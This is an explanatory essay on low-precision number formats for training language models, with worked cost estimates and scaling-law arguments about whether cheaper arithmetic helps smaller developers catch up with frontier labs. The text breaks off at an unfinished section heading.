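# Does low-precision training change who can train frontier AI models?

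## Number formats and the cost of a training run

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nearly all of the work in training is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices) on specialised chips called GPUs, most of which come from the American company NVIDIA. Computers have traditionally used 16 or 32 binary digits, or bits, for each number in these calculations. Low-precision training uses 8 bits or fewer for most of the multiplications. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, and a chip can multiply more of them per second, but they are rounded more coarsely.

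Chip designers have been moving toward shorter number formats for a decade. Anand and Su (2025) trace this history in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*. The standard was once FP32, a 32-bit format. NVIDIA's Volta chips sped up 16-bit multiplication in 2017, and Google's researchers designed another 16-bit format, bfloat16 (BF16), a year later. NVIDIA's Hopper chips then added 8-bit formats, and its Blackwell chips added 4-bit ones. BF16 is still the usual baseline for measuring what a shorter format saves and loses.

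Training one of the most capable models costs so much that only a few companies do it. If the arithmetic became several times cheaper, more organisations might be able to join them. But the largest developers might gain the most, because they do the most arithmetic, or the saving might be small compared with costs that have little to do with arithmetic. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing what the number formats are and how they affect the cost of training.

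### How a few bits hold a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, several bits hold an exponent, which picks a power of two, and the rest hold a fraction, which places the number between that power of two and the next:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

BF16 has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. More exponent bits widen the range from the smallest to the largest number a format can hold, and more fraction bits make the steps between numbers finer. For example, 3.4 is 1.7 × 2, and with seven fraction bits the 0.7 is rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/128, which is 90/128. BF16 therefore stores 3.4 as 3.40625, an error of about 0.2%.

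Four-bit numbers have very little range or precision. The usual format, E2M1, has 1 sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit. Its sixteen bit patterns stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The number 3.4 has to be rounded to 3, an error of 12%. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, which describes how the AI company trained a model called Inkling 2 Small, points out that one such error is small but that the errors accumulate, because rounding happens in every layer and at every training step.

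E2M1's narrow range is as much of a problem as its coarse spacing. Its largest value is only twelve times its smallest positive one, while the numbers inside a model spread much more widely. Without adjustment, large values would all become 6 and small ones would become 0.

### Sharing a scale within a block

Block scaling handles the limited range of 4-bit numbers. The chip divides a row of numbers into small blocks, finds the largest magnitude in each, and divides the block by a scale that puts this value at or near the top of the 4-bit range. It stores the 4-bit results with the scale and multiplies by the scale afterwards. For E2M1, the ideal scale is the block's largest magnitude divided by 6.

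*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Agrusa, Chang, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2025) describes two 4-bit formats that scale values differently. MXFP4, an open industry format, uses one scale for each block of 32 values and allows only powers of two as scales. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, uses one for each block of 16 and stores it as an 8-bit floating-point number with 3 fraction bits (E4M3), so the scale can be much closer to the ideal. NVFP4 also uses a 32-bit scale for the entire matrix to keep the block scales within range.

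For example, a block containing 0.2, −0.9, 1.4 and 3.4 has an ideal scale of 3.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.567. The closest scales available in MXFP4 are 0.5 and 1, and the usual practice is to round up to 1 so that the largest value does not overflow. NVFP4 (leaving aside its matrix-wide scale) can use 0.5625. Dividing 3.4 by 0.5625 gives 6.04, which rounds to 6, and multiplying 6 by 0.5625 gives 3.375.

| Original | Restored from MXFP4 (scale 1) | Restored from NVFP4 (scale 0.5625) |
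|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.281 |
| −0.9 | −1 | −0.844 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 3.4 | 3 | 3.375 |

The errors add up to 0.8 for MXFP4 and 0.44 for NVFP4, although NVFP4 represents 1.4 less accurately. The example favors NVFP4 because a largest value just above 3 is the worst case for MXFP4, leaving the values 4 and 6 unused. If the largest value had been exactly 6, both formats would have used a scale of 1 and given the same answers.

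MXFP8 applies the MXFP4 scheme to 8-bit values. Its most common variant has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, so neighbouring values differ by at most about 12.5% over most of the range, compared with 33% to 50% for MXFP4's E2M1 values of 1 and above.

An NVFP4 block holds 16 four-bit values and one 8-bit scale, so it takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value.

| Format | Values per block | Bits per value, scale included | Peak rate on GB300 (petaFLOPS) |
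|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | no blocks | 16 | 2.5 |
| MXFP8 | 32 | 8.25 | 5 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 15 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | 15 |

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a multiplication or addition, and a petaFLOPS is 10^15 of them per second. The peak rate is the most a chip can do in a given format. The GB300 is a system built around NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chip, which NVIDIA also sells as the B300. The BF16, MXFP8 and NVFP4 rates come from Thinking Machines Lab. The MXFP4 rate follows from the report by Agrusa and colleagues that both 4-bit formats run at six times the BF16 rate on this chip.

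NVIDIA's specification for a rack of 72 of these chips lists 360 petaFLOPS for BF16, or 5 per chip, which is twice the 2.5 used here. The higher figure almost certainly assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips matrix entries set to zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so the lower figures are relevant.

The sixfold ratio also partly reflects NVIDIA's choice to increase the newer chip's 4-bit rate but not its 8-bit rate. By NVIDIA's figures, the original Blackwell chip reaches 10 petaFLOPS in NVFP4 and Blackwell Ultra reaches 15, while both reach 5 in FP8, the family of 8-bit floating-point formats.

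### The three multiplications in each layer

A model is a stack of layers. Most of its parameters are in linear layers, each of which multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*. Training requires three matrix multiplications for each linear layer.

- The forward multiplication computes the layer's output, *y = Wx*. At the end of the stack the model makes a prediction, and the training program measures how bad it was. This measure is the loss.
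- The activation-gradient multiplication works backwards. It takes *g*, the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's output, and computes *Wᵀg*, the sensitivity to the layer's input, which the layer below needs in turn.
- The weight-gradient multiplication computes *gxᵀ*, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed. The program uses this to update the weights.

All three multiplications can take low-precision inputs. In the NVFP4 method of Agrusa and colleagues, the chip multiplies 4-bit values, sums the products within a block, applies the two blocks' scales and adds up the results in 32 bits. A developer can also use different formats for different multiplications. For Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab ran the forward multiplication of certain layers in NVFP4 and kept both backward ones in MXFP8, because backward passes are very sensitive to rounding that leans consistently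 in one direction. That choice limits the speedup. If a third of the arithmetic runs three times as fast and the rest does not change, the arithmetic as a whole runs at most 1.29 times as fast as it would in MXFP8 throughout.

Much else usually stays in higher precision. Agrusa and colleagues kept BF16 or FP32 for the table that turns words into vectors, the final output layer, the normalisation steps that keep values in a steady range, and attention, which relates each word to the others in the text. They also left 16% of the linear layers in BF16 because training broke down when all of them used 4 bits.

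The chip multiplies with a lower-precision copy of the weights, but the program also keeps a master copy in FP32 and applies the updates to that. It does this because BF16 can lose small updates. An update may change a weight of 1 by 0.0001, but the next BF16 number above 1 is 1 + 1/128, so the result rounds back to 1. The optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates, keeps two running averages per weight, and NVIDIA's low-precision training software stores these in FP32 as well. The master copy and the two averages together take 12 bytes per parameter, whatever format the multiplications use.

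### Counting the operations

The three multiplications give a rule of thumb for the size of a training run. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, a token being a word or piece of a word. That is 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The two backward multiplications cost 2 each, so the total is 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The rule leaves out attention's own multiplications, which grow with the length of the texts, but it is close enough for estimating costs.

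Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many separate sub-networks, the experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, those that take part in processing one token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. It needs 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as an ordinary (dense) model of 32 billion parameters trained on as many tokens. But the chips still have to hold every expert in memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, the master weights and running averages take up 12 terabytes. Storing them takes at least 42 Blackwell Ultra chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, and any 4-bit numbers need additional memory.

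The rule describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens. In the later stage of reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating these attempts is slow because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory for each new token. Shorter numbers reduce the amount of data to fetch, which saves time apart from any gain in peak rate.

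### From operations to dollars

No training run reaches a chip's peak rate. Chips wait for data, for memory and for each other. The share of the peak that a run does achieve is its utilisation, and with it the cost of a run is

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

with the time converted from seconds to hours.

Agrusa and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 12 billion × 10 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the run uses B300s in BF16 at 40% utilisation, each chip does 10^15 operations per second and the run takes 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. That is 200,000 chip-hours, or a little over eight days on 1,000 chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 per hour on 28 November 2026, so the run would cost $2.17 million.

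| Format and utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 40% | 200,000 | $2.17 million |
| MXFP8 at 40% | 100,000 | $1.09 million |
| NVFP4 at 40% | 33,000 | $0.36 million |
| NVFP4 at 20% | 67,000 | $0.72 million |

The third row is based on peak rates and is not realistic. Suppose the layers that stay in BF16 account for 16% of the arithmetic, and each format runs at 40% of its own peak. The BF16 part takes 16% of the original time and the rest takes 84% ÷ 6 = 14%, so the run is 3.3 times as fast, not six. Utilisation falls to 22% of the NVFP4 peak, even before counting attention or communication between chips. NVIDIA measured a drop of this kind on B200 chips, the original Blackwell. For a model of 8 billion parameters, it recorded 1,165 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 1,850 in NVFP4, or about 47% and 18.5% of their respective peaks. The NVFP4 run was 1.59 times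 as fast, compared with the four times implied by the peak rates.

Lower precision raises the peak rate and lowers utilisation, but does not change the number of parameters. It may require more training tokens if rounding makes the model learn less from each one. In a test with a model of 8 billion parameters, Agrusa and colleagues found that MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, which would add 36% to the cost of training.

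The hourly price depends somewhat on the number format, because the formats come with particular chips. EconoTimes gives a price of $2.95 an hour for the H100, a Hopper chip with a peak of 2 petaFLOPS in FP8 and no fast 4-bit arithmetic. An hour of 8-bit arithmetic costs about $1.48 per petaFLOPS of peak rate on the H100 and $2.17 on the B300. In NVFP4, the B300 figure falls to $0.72. At those prices, a renter who has no use for 4-bit arithmetic may do better with the H100.

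Any such price soon goes out of date. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rental prices have risen over the year, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus and falling rates in recent weeks. A developer that owns its chips, or rents them for years at a time, will pay a different amount. The formula also covers only a single run and leaves out the cost of failed attempts, experiments, staff and data.

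### Whose access, and to what

Three kinds of organisation come into the question, and the sums involved are far apart.

Frontier developers are the few companies whose models are the most capable at a given time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Agrusa and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP (one yottaFLOP is 10^24 operations). Under the same assumptions as the BF16 example, a run of 100 yottaFLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs $300 million.

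Followers, such as the Chinese company Moonshot AI, train strong models some months behind the frontier. By the same formula, training the mixture-of-experts model described above, which has 32 billion active parameters, would cost $8.7 million. A well-funded company could afford that, though it would also have to pay for everything the formula omits.

Small groups, such as university laboratories, work at a much smaller scale. For their study of low-precision training, Anand and Su, at Harvard's Kempner Institute, trained nearly a thousand language models, the largest of which took 5 × 10^19 FLOP. At the rates used here, that is 14 hours on one chip, or about $150. A frontier run of 100 yottaFLOP is two million times larger. A threefold saving could cut the cost of training the 12-billion-parameter model from $2.17 million to about $0.7 million, which might matter a good deal to a consortium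 of universities but would still leave it far from the frontier.

"Access" also has two meanings, and people who disagree about low precision are sometimes not talking about the same one. The first is the ability to train a model as good as last year's best. Here the target stands still. If last year's best model took 100 yottaFLOP, a threefold saving cuts the price of matching it from $300 million to $100 million, and every organisation with a budget between those two figures can now afford the run. (Better algorithms and data lower the price too, for reasons unrelated to precision.)

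The second is the ability to train one of this year's best models, and the compute this requires can rise because frontier developers can use the same formats. If a frontier developer spends $300 million on a run and a follower spends $30 million, they can afford about 100 and 10 yottaFLOP in BF16. A threefold saving raises these amounts to 300 and 30, so the follower has three times as much compute as before but still only a tenth of the frontier developer's. If only the follower made the saving, the frontier developer's lead would shrink to a factor of about three. If only the frontier developer had chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic, its lead would grow to a factor of thirty.

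## The view that cheaper arithmetic lets more organisations train

People who expect low precision to widen access argue mainly that more organisations can afford a cheaper training run. VentureBeat, a technology news site, concluded from NVIDIA's work on NVFP4 that costs would fall until "many more organizations can train their own bespoke models from scratch" instead of only fine-tuning existing ones (training them further for a particular use). Shar Narasimhan, a product director at NVIDIA, told the site that highly specialised models could come from "mid-sized enterprises or startups, not just hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies).

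NVIDIA sells the chips, so it gains from every organisation that starts training. It also has a reason to want smaller customers, as the journalist 박 (2026) explains in *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발*. A few large AI and cloud companies account for much of the demand for AI computing, and some of them are developing their own chips. NVIDIA makes a different case to those large customers. Its *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* says that "AI factories" with fixed power budgets can process more tokens on the same hardware and train larger frontier models.

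The claim about smaller companies is most convincing for specialised models. A company that wants a model for one kind of work only needs it to be good enough for that work, even if OpenAI trains something larger. With the 1.59-fold speed-up that NVIDIA measured on a smaller model, the $2.17 million training run for the 12-billion-parameter model would cost about $1.37 million, which might fit such a company's budget. But NVIDIA's argument does not show that the same company could get near the frontier.

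### Diminishing returns to compute

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that "meek" models, those whose developers have small, fixed budgets, will approach the performance of frontier models because each further increase in compute improves a model by less. The argument is about compute in general and does not depend on number formats.

It begins with a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs that predicts a model's loss from its training compute C in FLOP:

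loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. Ten times the compute lowers it by only 30%, and halving it takes almost 90 times the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then let compute grow. Better hardware multiplies the FLOP that a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms let each FLOP do the work of 2.8 FLOP from a year earlier. Every developer gets both, so a fixed budget buys 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times as much "effective" compute each year. The largest developers also multiply their spending by 3.57 a year, so their effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The researchers derive the 3.57 figure from the growth of training compute between 2010 and 2022.

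Suppose both developers start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 FLOP at the paper's prices, about twice the largest run in Anand and Su's study. After t years the difference between their losses is

1070 × [(10^20 × 3.92^t)^−0.155 − (10^20 × 14^t)^−0.155] ≈ 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

The fixed-budget developer's reducible loss falls by 19% a year and the other's by 34%.

| Year | Largest budget | Reducible loss, $1,000 budget | Reducible loss, largest budget | Difference | Ratio |
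|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 |

The difference in loss grows at first, then shrinks because both losses are approaching the same floor and the model with the larger budget has less room to improve. The peak comes after 3.3 years by the paper's formula, although Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, puts it at roughly five. With an older scaling law that has a smaller exponent, it comes after about ten. These years are counted from when the fixed budget was itself enough to train a leading model, so the largest developers' advantage over someone with GPT-2's 2019 budget should already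 have peaked. Murray quotes Lynch advising businesses to think of scale as "a short-term strategy".

The same equations are less encouraging when the gap is measured in years rather than in loss. The $1,000 developer needs 9.7 years to reach the leader's year-5 loss and 19.3 years to reach the leader's year-10 loss. Its delay roughly doubles, from 4.7 to 9.3 years, while the difference in loss halves.

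There is little evidence from real models that small training budgets catch up, so for now that claim depends on the equations. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models' scores on a commercial leaderboard had converged with those of the best models, but they had selected the cheap models by what customers pay to run them. They had only a rough proxy for training budgets, the number of parameters, and by that measure the difference in scores looked constant or growing. They call this second result inconclusive.

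### Lower precision as a multiplier

Low precision fits easily into Gundlach and colleagues' equations as a multiplier on compute, C. If a number format makes every run m times as fast at the same hourly price, every budget buys m times as much compute. Assuming the coarser rounding does no harm, replacing C with m × C multiplies every developer's reducible loss by m^−0.155, and the difference in loss between any two developers shrinks by the same factor.

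Measured gains are well below the sixfold peak rate. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter model, reports a speed-up of about 20% over BF16 for a standard NVFP4 method. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling 2 Small 8% faster than it could have using MXFP8 throughout. The 1.59 figure comes from NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, which gives 1.32 for MXFP8 alone. The last column of the table below shows how long a developer with a fixed budget would otherwise wait for better hardware and algorithms to provide the same gain.

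| Speed-up | Cut in reducible loss | Equivalent wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (Inkling 2 Small, over MXFP8) | 1.2% | 3 weeks |
| 1.2 (*Dory1.0-4B*, over BF16) | 2.8% | 7 weeks |
| 1.59 (NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model, over BF16) | 7% | 4 months |
| 6 (ratio of peak rates on GB300) | 24% | 16 months |

A developer can go from 16 bits to 4 only once, whereas hardware and algorithms improve every year. In this model, low precision helps developers with less compute, but other factors account for almost all of their catching up.

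It also matters little who gets the speed-up. Without one, the difference in loss in year 5 is 0.185. It falls to 0.172 if both developers gain a factor of 1.59, and to 0.164 if only the smaller one does. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is more pessimistic because it compares amounts of compute, and a shared gain leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues compare losses, which respond weakly to compute. Whether the hopeful view holds depends on whether compute or loss better reflects what people want from a model.

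### What a small difference in loss can hide

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and some abilities hardly affect it. For example, few tokens in a large body of text involve elementary arithmetic, but predicting them requires the rules of arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem. They are also unsure whether their model applies to training on synthetic data or with reinforcement learning, both of which frontier developers now rely on, because it assumes a fixed body of human text that every language model is learning to predict.

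Small differences in error rate also matter more on long tasks. Suppose a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, and one failure ruins the whole task. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. A difference of half a percentage point, barely visible on a test of single steps, therefore doubles the length of the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sets out this argument, with the caution that real models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

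A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson took up the problem with two colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that convergence depends on how one measures performance. If a measure has an upper limit, as a test score does at 100%, a developer whose effective compute keeps growing will eventually catch up on it, however fast the leader's budget grows. If a measure has no limit, the lead disappears only when performance grows more slowly than log log C (given a technical condition on smooth growth), which rises by just 0.69 as C goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP. Most unlimited measures of interest grow much faster than that, so the lead on them persists.

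Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. She will notice less and less difference between a cheap model and the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can manage, and the best model keeps its advantage for him.

Their published code shows how far the two measures can diverge. It uses a trend from the evaluation group METR, which has the length of software tasks that the best models complete with a 50% success rate doubling every seven months. The code moves a developer with a fixed budget along the same trend at 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023.

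| Years after GPT-4 | Success on a one-hour task, best model / fixed budget | Task length at 50% success, best model / fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% / 69% | 37 hours / 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 99.97% / 97% | 14,000 hours / 67 hours |

After ten years the models are nearly equal on the one-hour task, but the best one can take on a project about 200 times as long. Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. A seven-month doubling may well not last ten years, but the divergence does not depend on the exact rate.

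Error rates fall roughly in proportion to reducible loss, so the ratio column in the earlier table also approximates how many times longer the leader's models' tasks can be than those the smaller developer's models can handle. The ratio keeps rising after the difference in loss has peaked, from 1.8 in year 3 to 19 in year 15. A low-precision speed-up that everyone shares multiplies both losses by the same number and leaves the ratio unchanged. With 1.59 times the compute, both developers' models could handle tasks about 7% longer.

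The hopeful view is therefore right about the many tasks where improvement stops being useful beyond some level. Chess is the clearest case, since a cheap smartphone now beats the world champion and a stronger engine adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* cites many reports that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are useful coding agents on modest consumer hardware and approach the best closed models of late 2025. At the frontier, performance still depends mostly on compute. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models, co-written by Thompson, in which scale explained 80% to 90% of frontier performance.

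Buyers' behaviour suggests which kind of work they value. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a singularly important measure, because the largest developers can keep raising their budgets only while better models bring in enough money to justify it. If revenue stopped keeping up, the gap in compute might shrink. But in competitions where the best model takes the whole reward, even a tiny lead is enough to win it.

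The available figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models and handles about 1% of world spending on running them. From May to September 2025, according to MIT Sloan, closed models processed close to 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned nearly 96% of the revenue, or about six times as much per token as open models. In a later snapshot from Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, open-weight models had 69% of the tokens, but the snapshot does not include revenue. If closed models still earned six times as much per token, they would be taking about 73% of the revenue with 31% of the tokens.

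## The view that the largest developers gain most

OpenAI can buy the same chips as a mid-sized company and use the same number formats. Cheaper training runs let the smaller company train a model it couldn't afford before, but they also let OpenAI train one that was previously too expensive for anyone. People who stress OpenAI's gain expect low precision to spread existing capabilities while the largest developers stay ahead, perhaps by more than they are now.

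### Access and performance

The argument was originally about data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, considered what would happen if machine learning needed fewer examples. They distinguished an access effect, where more organisations can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each organisation gets better performance from the data it already has. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same distinction to computing power.

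Their model has two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* operations, and those operations produce a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms. Low precision mainly improves f_h, because a dollar buys more operations. Pilz and colleagues credit specialised hardware, including support for shorter number formats, with raising price performance by up to a factor of ten. If rounding makes a model learn less from each operation, f_a falls and offsets part of the gain.

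Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first and for a while has little or no competition. The company follows, and then the individual, but by then the large investor can train a better model.

This model is conceptual, and the slopes of its curves have not been measured. Its basic form assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Most of the disagreement about who gains is about the first two assumptions.

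### A developer with $10 million and one with $1 billion

At the BF16 prices used earlier, about $3 million per yottaFLOP, a developer with $10 million can afford a training run of 3.3 yottaFLOP, and one with $1 billion can afford 330 yottaFLOP. Suppose a new method makes training twice as efficient. The table shows each developer's effective compute, in yottaFLOP at the old efficiency.

| Case | Smaller developer | Larger developer | Ratio |
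|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 3.3 | 330 | 100 |
| Both adopt it | 6.6 | 660 | 100 |
| Only the smaller developer has adopted it | 6.6 | 330 | 50 |
| Only the larger developer has adopted it | 3.3 | 660 | 200 |
| Both adopt it, and the larger one halves its budget | 6.6 | 330 | 50 |
| Both adopt it, and the larger one spends $1.5 billion | 6.6 | 990 | 150 |

When both adopt the method, the ratio stays at 100 and the ranking doesn't change. As Tucker and colleagues point out, the gain then makes no difference in a winner-take-all market.

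The smaller developer does catch up sooner with what the larger one has already done. Suppose both budgets stay fixed and a dollar buys 3.92 times as much effective compute each year as the year before, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use. The smaller developer can then match any run by the larger one 3.4 years later. A method that doubles training efficiency cuts this delay to 2.9 years for runs the larger developer made before adopting it. But the larger developer also reaches each new level six months sooner, so the delay for its later runs is still 3.4 years.

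Adopting a method early changes the ratio only until the other side adopts it too, and how long that takes depends on whether the method is public. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to have the advantage, because they can hire more of the best researchers and have become reluctant to publish their findings. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their own teams can probably use earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. Low precision is less secret than most such advances, because NVIDIA publishes its training methods and anyone who can get the chips can try them.

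The Chinese company DeepSeek became the test case when it reported training its V3 model, largely in FP8, for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could apply DeepSeek's discoveries to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, unless they had already made similar ones in private. The two possibilities have different consequences. If the discoveries were new to the American companies, DeepSeek had a temporary advantage, as in the third row of the table. If they were not, the American companies had been in the fourth row, and DeepSeek's work moved everyone to the second, which narrowed the gap. (RAND's commentary is not independent support for the model, since Heim co-wrote both.)

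The same method may also help a larger developer more. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers who kept increasing their compute along the frontier gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers gained far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm does nothing for a developer without enough compute to exploit it. It isn't settled how general this pattern is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) left the question open for lack of frontier models trained at substantially different scales.

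If low precision had this bias and made the larger developer 2 times as efficient but the smaller one only 1.2 times, the ratio would rise from 100 to 167. The speed-ups reported so far can't show whether low precision has this bias, because they come from different methods and baselines.

### Does cheaper training raise spending?

The last two rows of the table depend on what the larger developer does with its savings. Its lead in compute shrinks if it trains the same model for half the money, but grows if the savings make bigger runs attractive enough that it raises its budget.

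People who expect budgets to rise often cite the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. In an essay prompted by DeepSeek's models, Epoch AI considers the paradox a poor guide because efficiency usually reduces consumption in today's energy markets. Drivers of more fuel-efficient cars, for example, mostly save fuel. Epoch AI instead treats an efficiency gain as a fall in the price of AI and considers the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else in the economy.

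The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to other goods, buyers increase the amount of AI they use, relative to other goods, by about σ%. They pay 1% less for each unit, so spending on AI relative to other spending changes by about (σ − 1)%. If σ is constant, halving the price of AI multiplies that spending ratio by 2^(σ−1). The ratio doubles when σ is 2, stays the same when σ is 1, and falls by 29% when σ is 0.5. Economists call AI a gross substitute for other goods in the first case and a gross complement in the last. (Training is only one part of the cost of AI, so halving the cost of training would lower the price by less than half.)

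Epoch AI expects σ to be above 1 because AI may be able to replace human labour. Wages and other pay for work make up about 60% of American GDP, while spending on all computing hardware makes up only about 0.6%. If AI could do any job, businesses would have reason to move much of their spending on labour to computing hardware.

The essay's historical evidence is weaker than its argument. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three a year. That refutes the claim that greater efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Better products and investors' enthusiasm might have raised budgets anyway.

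Epoch AI thinks the argument would fail under either of two conditions. The first is that deep learning stalls, so that larger training runs no longer produce new capabilities. Models have kept improving since the essay appeared. The second is saturation, where nearly everyone has an AI system good enough for routine tasks and has no use for a better one. Something like this happened with computers, whose share of American GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 and then declined, although computing kept getting cheaper. A good that starts as a gross substitute can therefore become a gross complement.

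For the largest developers to gain most, the method must also work in the largest runs, since a technique that helps only small models gives them no reason to spend more. For low precision, this depends on whether rounding errors do more harm as runs get longer.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used daily price changes on OpenRouter to estimate how much more customers buy when a provider cuts the price of a model. The short-run elasticity was just above one, so the extra usage roughly made up for the lower price. Some of those customers had presumably switched from other providers, so the response of the whole market would be smaller.

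Over longer periods, buyers seem to switch to more capable models. The price of models as good as the best of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, yet Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant. In a later version of the study, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year.

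### Putting the savings into stronger models

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the same behaviour from the developer's side in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He calls any improvement in efficiency a "compute multiplier". He says frontier developers often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. New hardware has the same effect. The speed-ups reported for low precision, from 1.08 to 1.59, would be small to medium multipliers on this scale.

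Amodei writes that the savings end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models, limited only by the company's financial resources", because a more intelligent model is worth so much. In his illustration, which uses invented figures, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If the pattern continued, a $1 billion model would solve 80%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 points, so a twofold multiplier adds 6. The two developers in the earlier example would go from 40% and 80% to 46% and 86%, leaving the gap at 40 points. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, the same doubling would shrink the difference in loss by 10%, from 0.086 to 0.078. The pattern in Amodei's illustration has to break down before scores reach 100%.

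Amodei knows first-hand how a frontier developer spends its money. He also had an interest in the conclusion, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend American restrictions on selling chips to China. If efficiency made large numbers of chips unnecessary, those restrictions would matter less.

A year later he put more weight on the limits to spending. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic's plans were relatively cautious because even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. According to Stellar Moments' notes on the same interview, a developer has to order data centres one to two years before it needs them, and could ruin itself if its revenue arrived a year late. This makes it less certain that the savings will lead to larger budgets, but it also suggests that a developer will use the savings for more training in the short run. Once it has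 committed to paying for its chips, finishing a run in half the time doesn't get half the money back, so the obvious use for the freed chip time is another run or a longer one.

### How many developers the market can support
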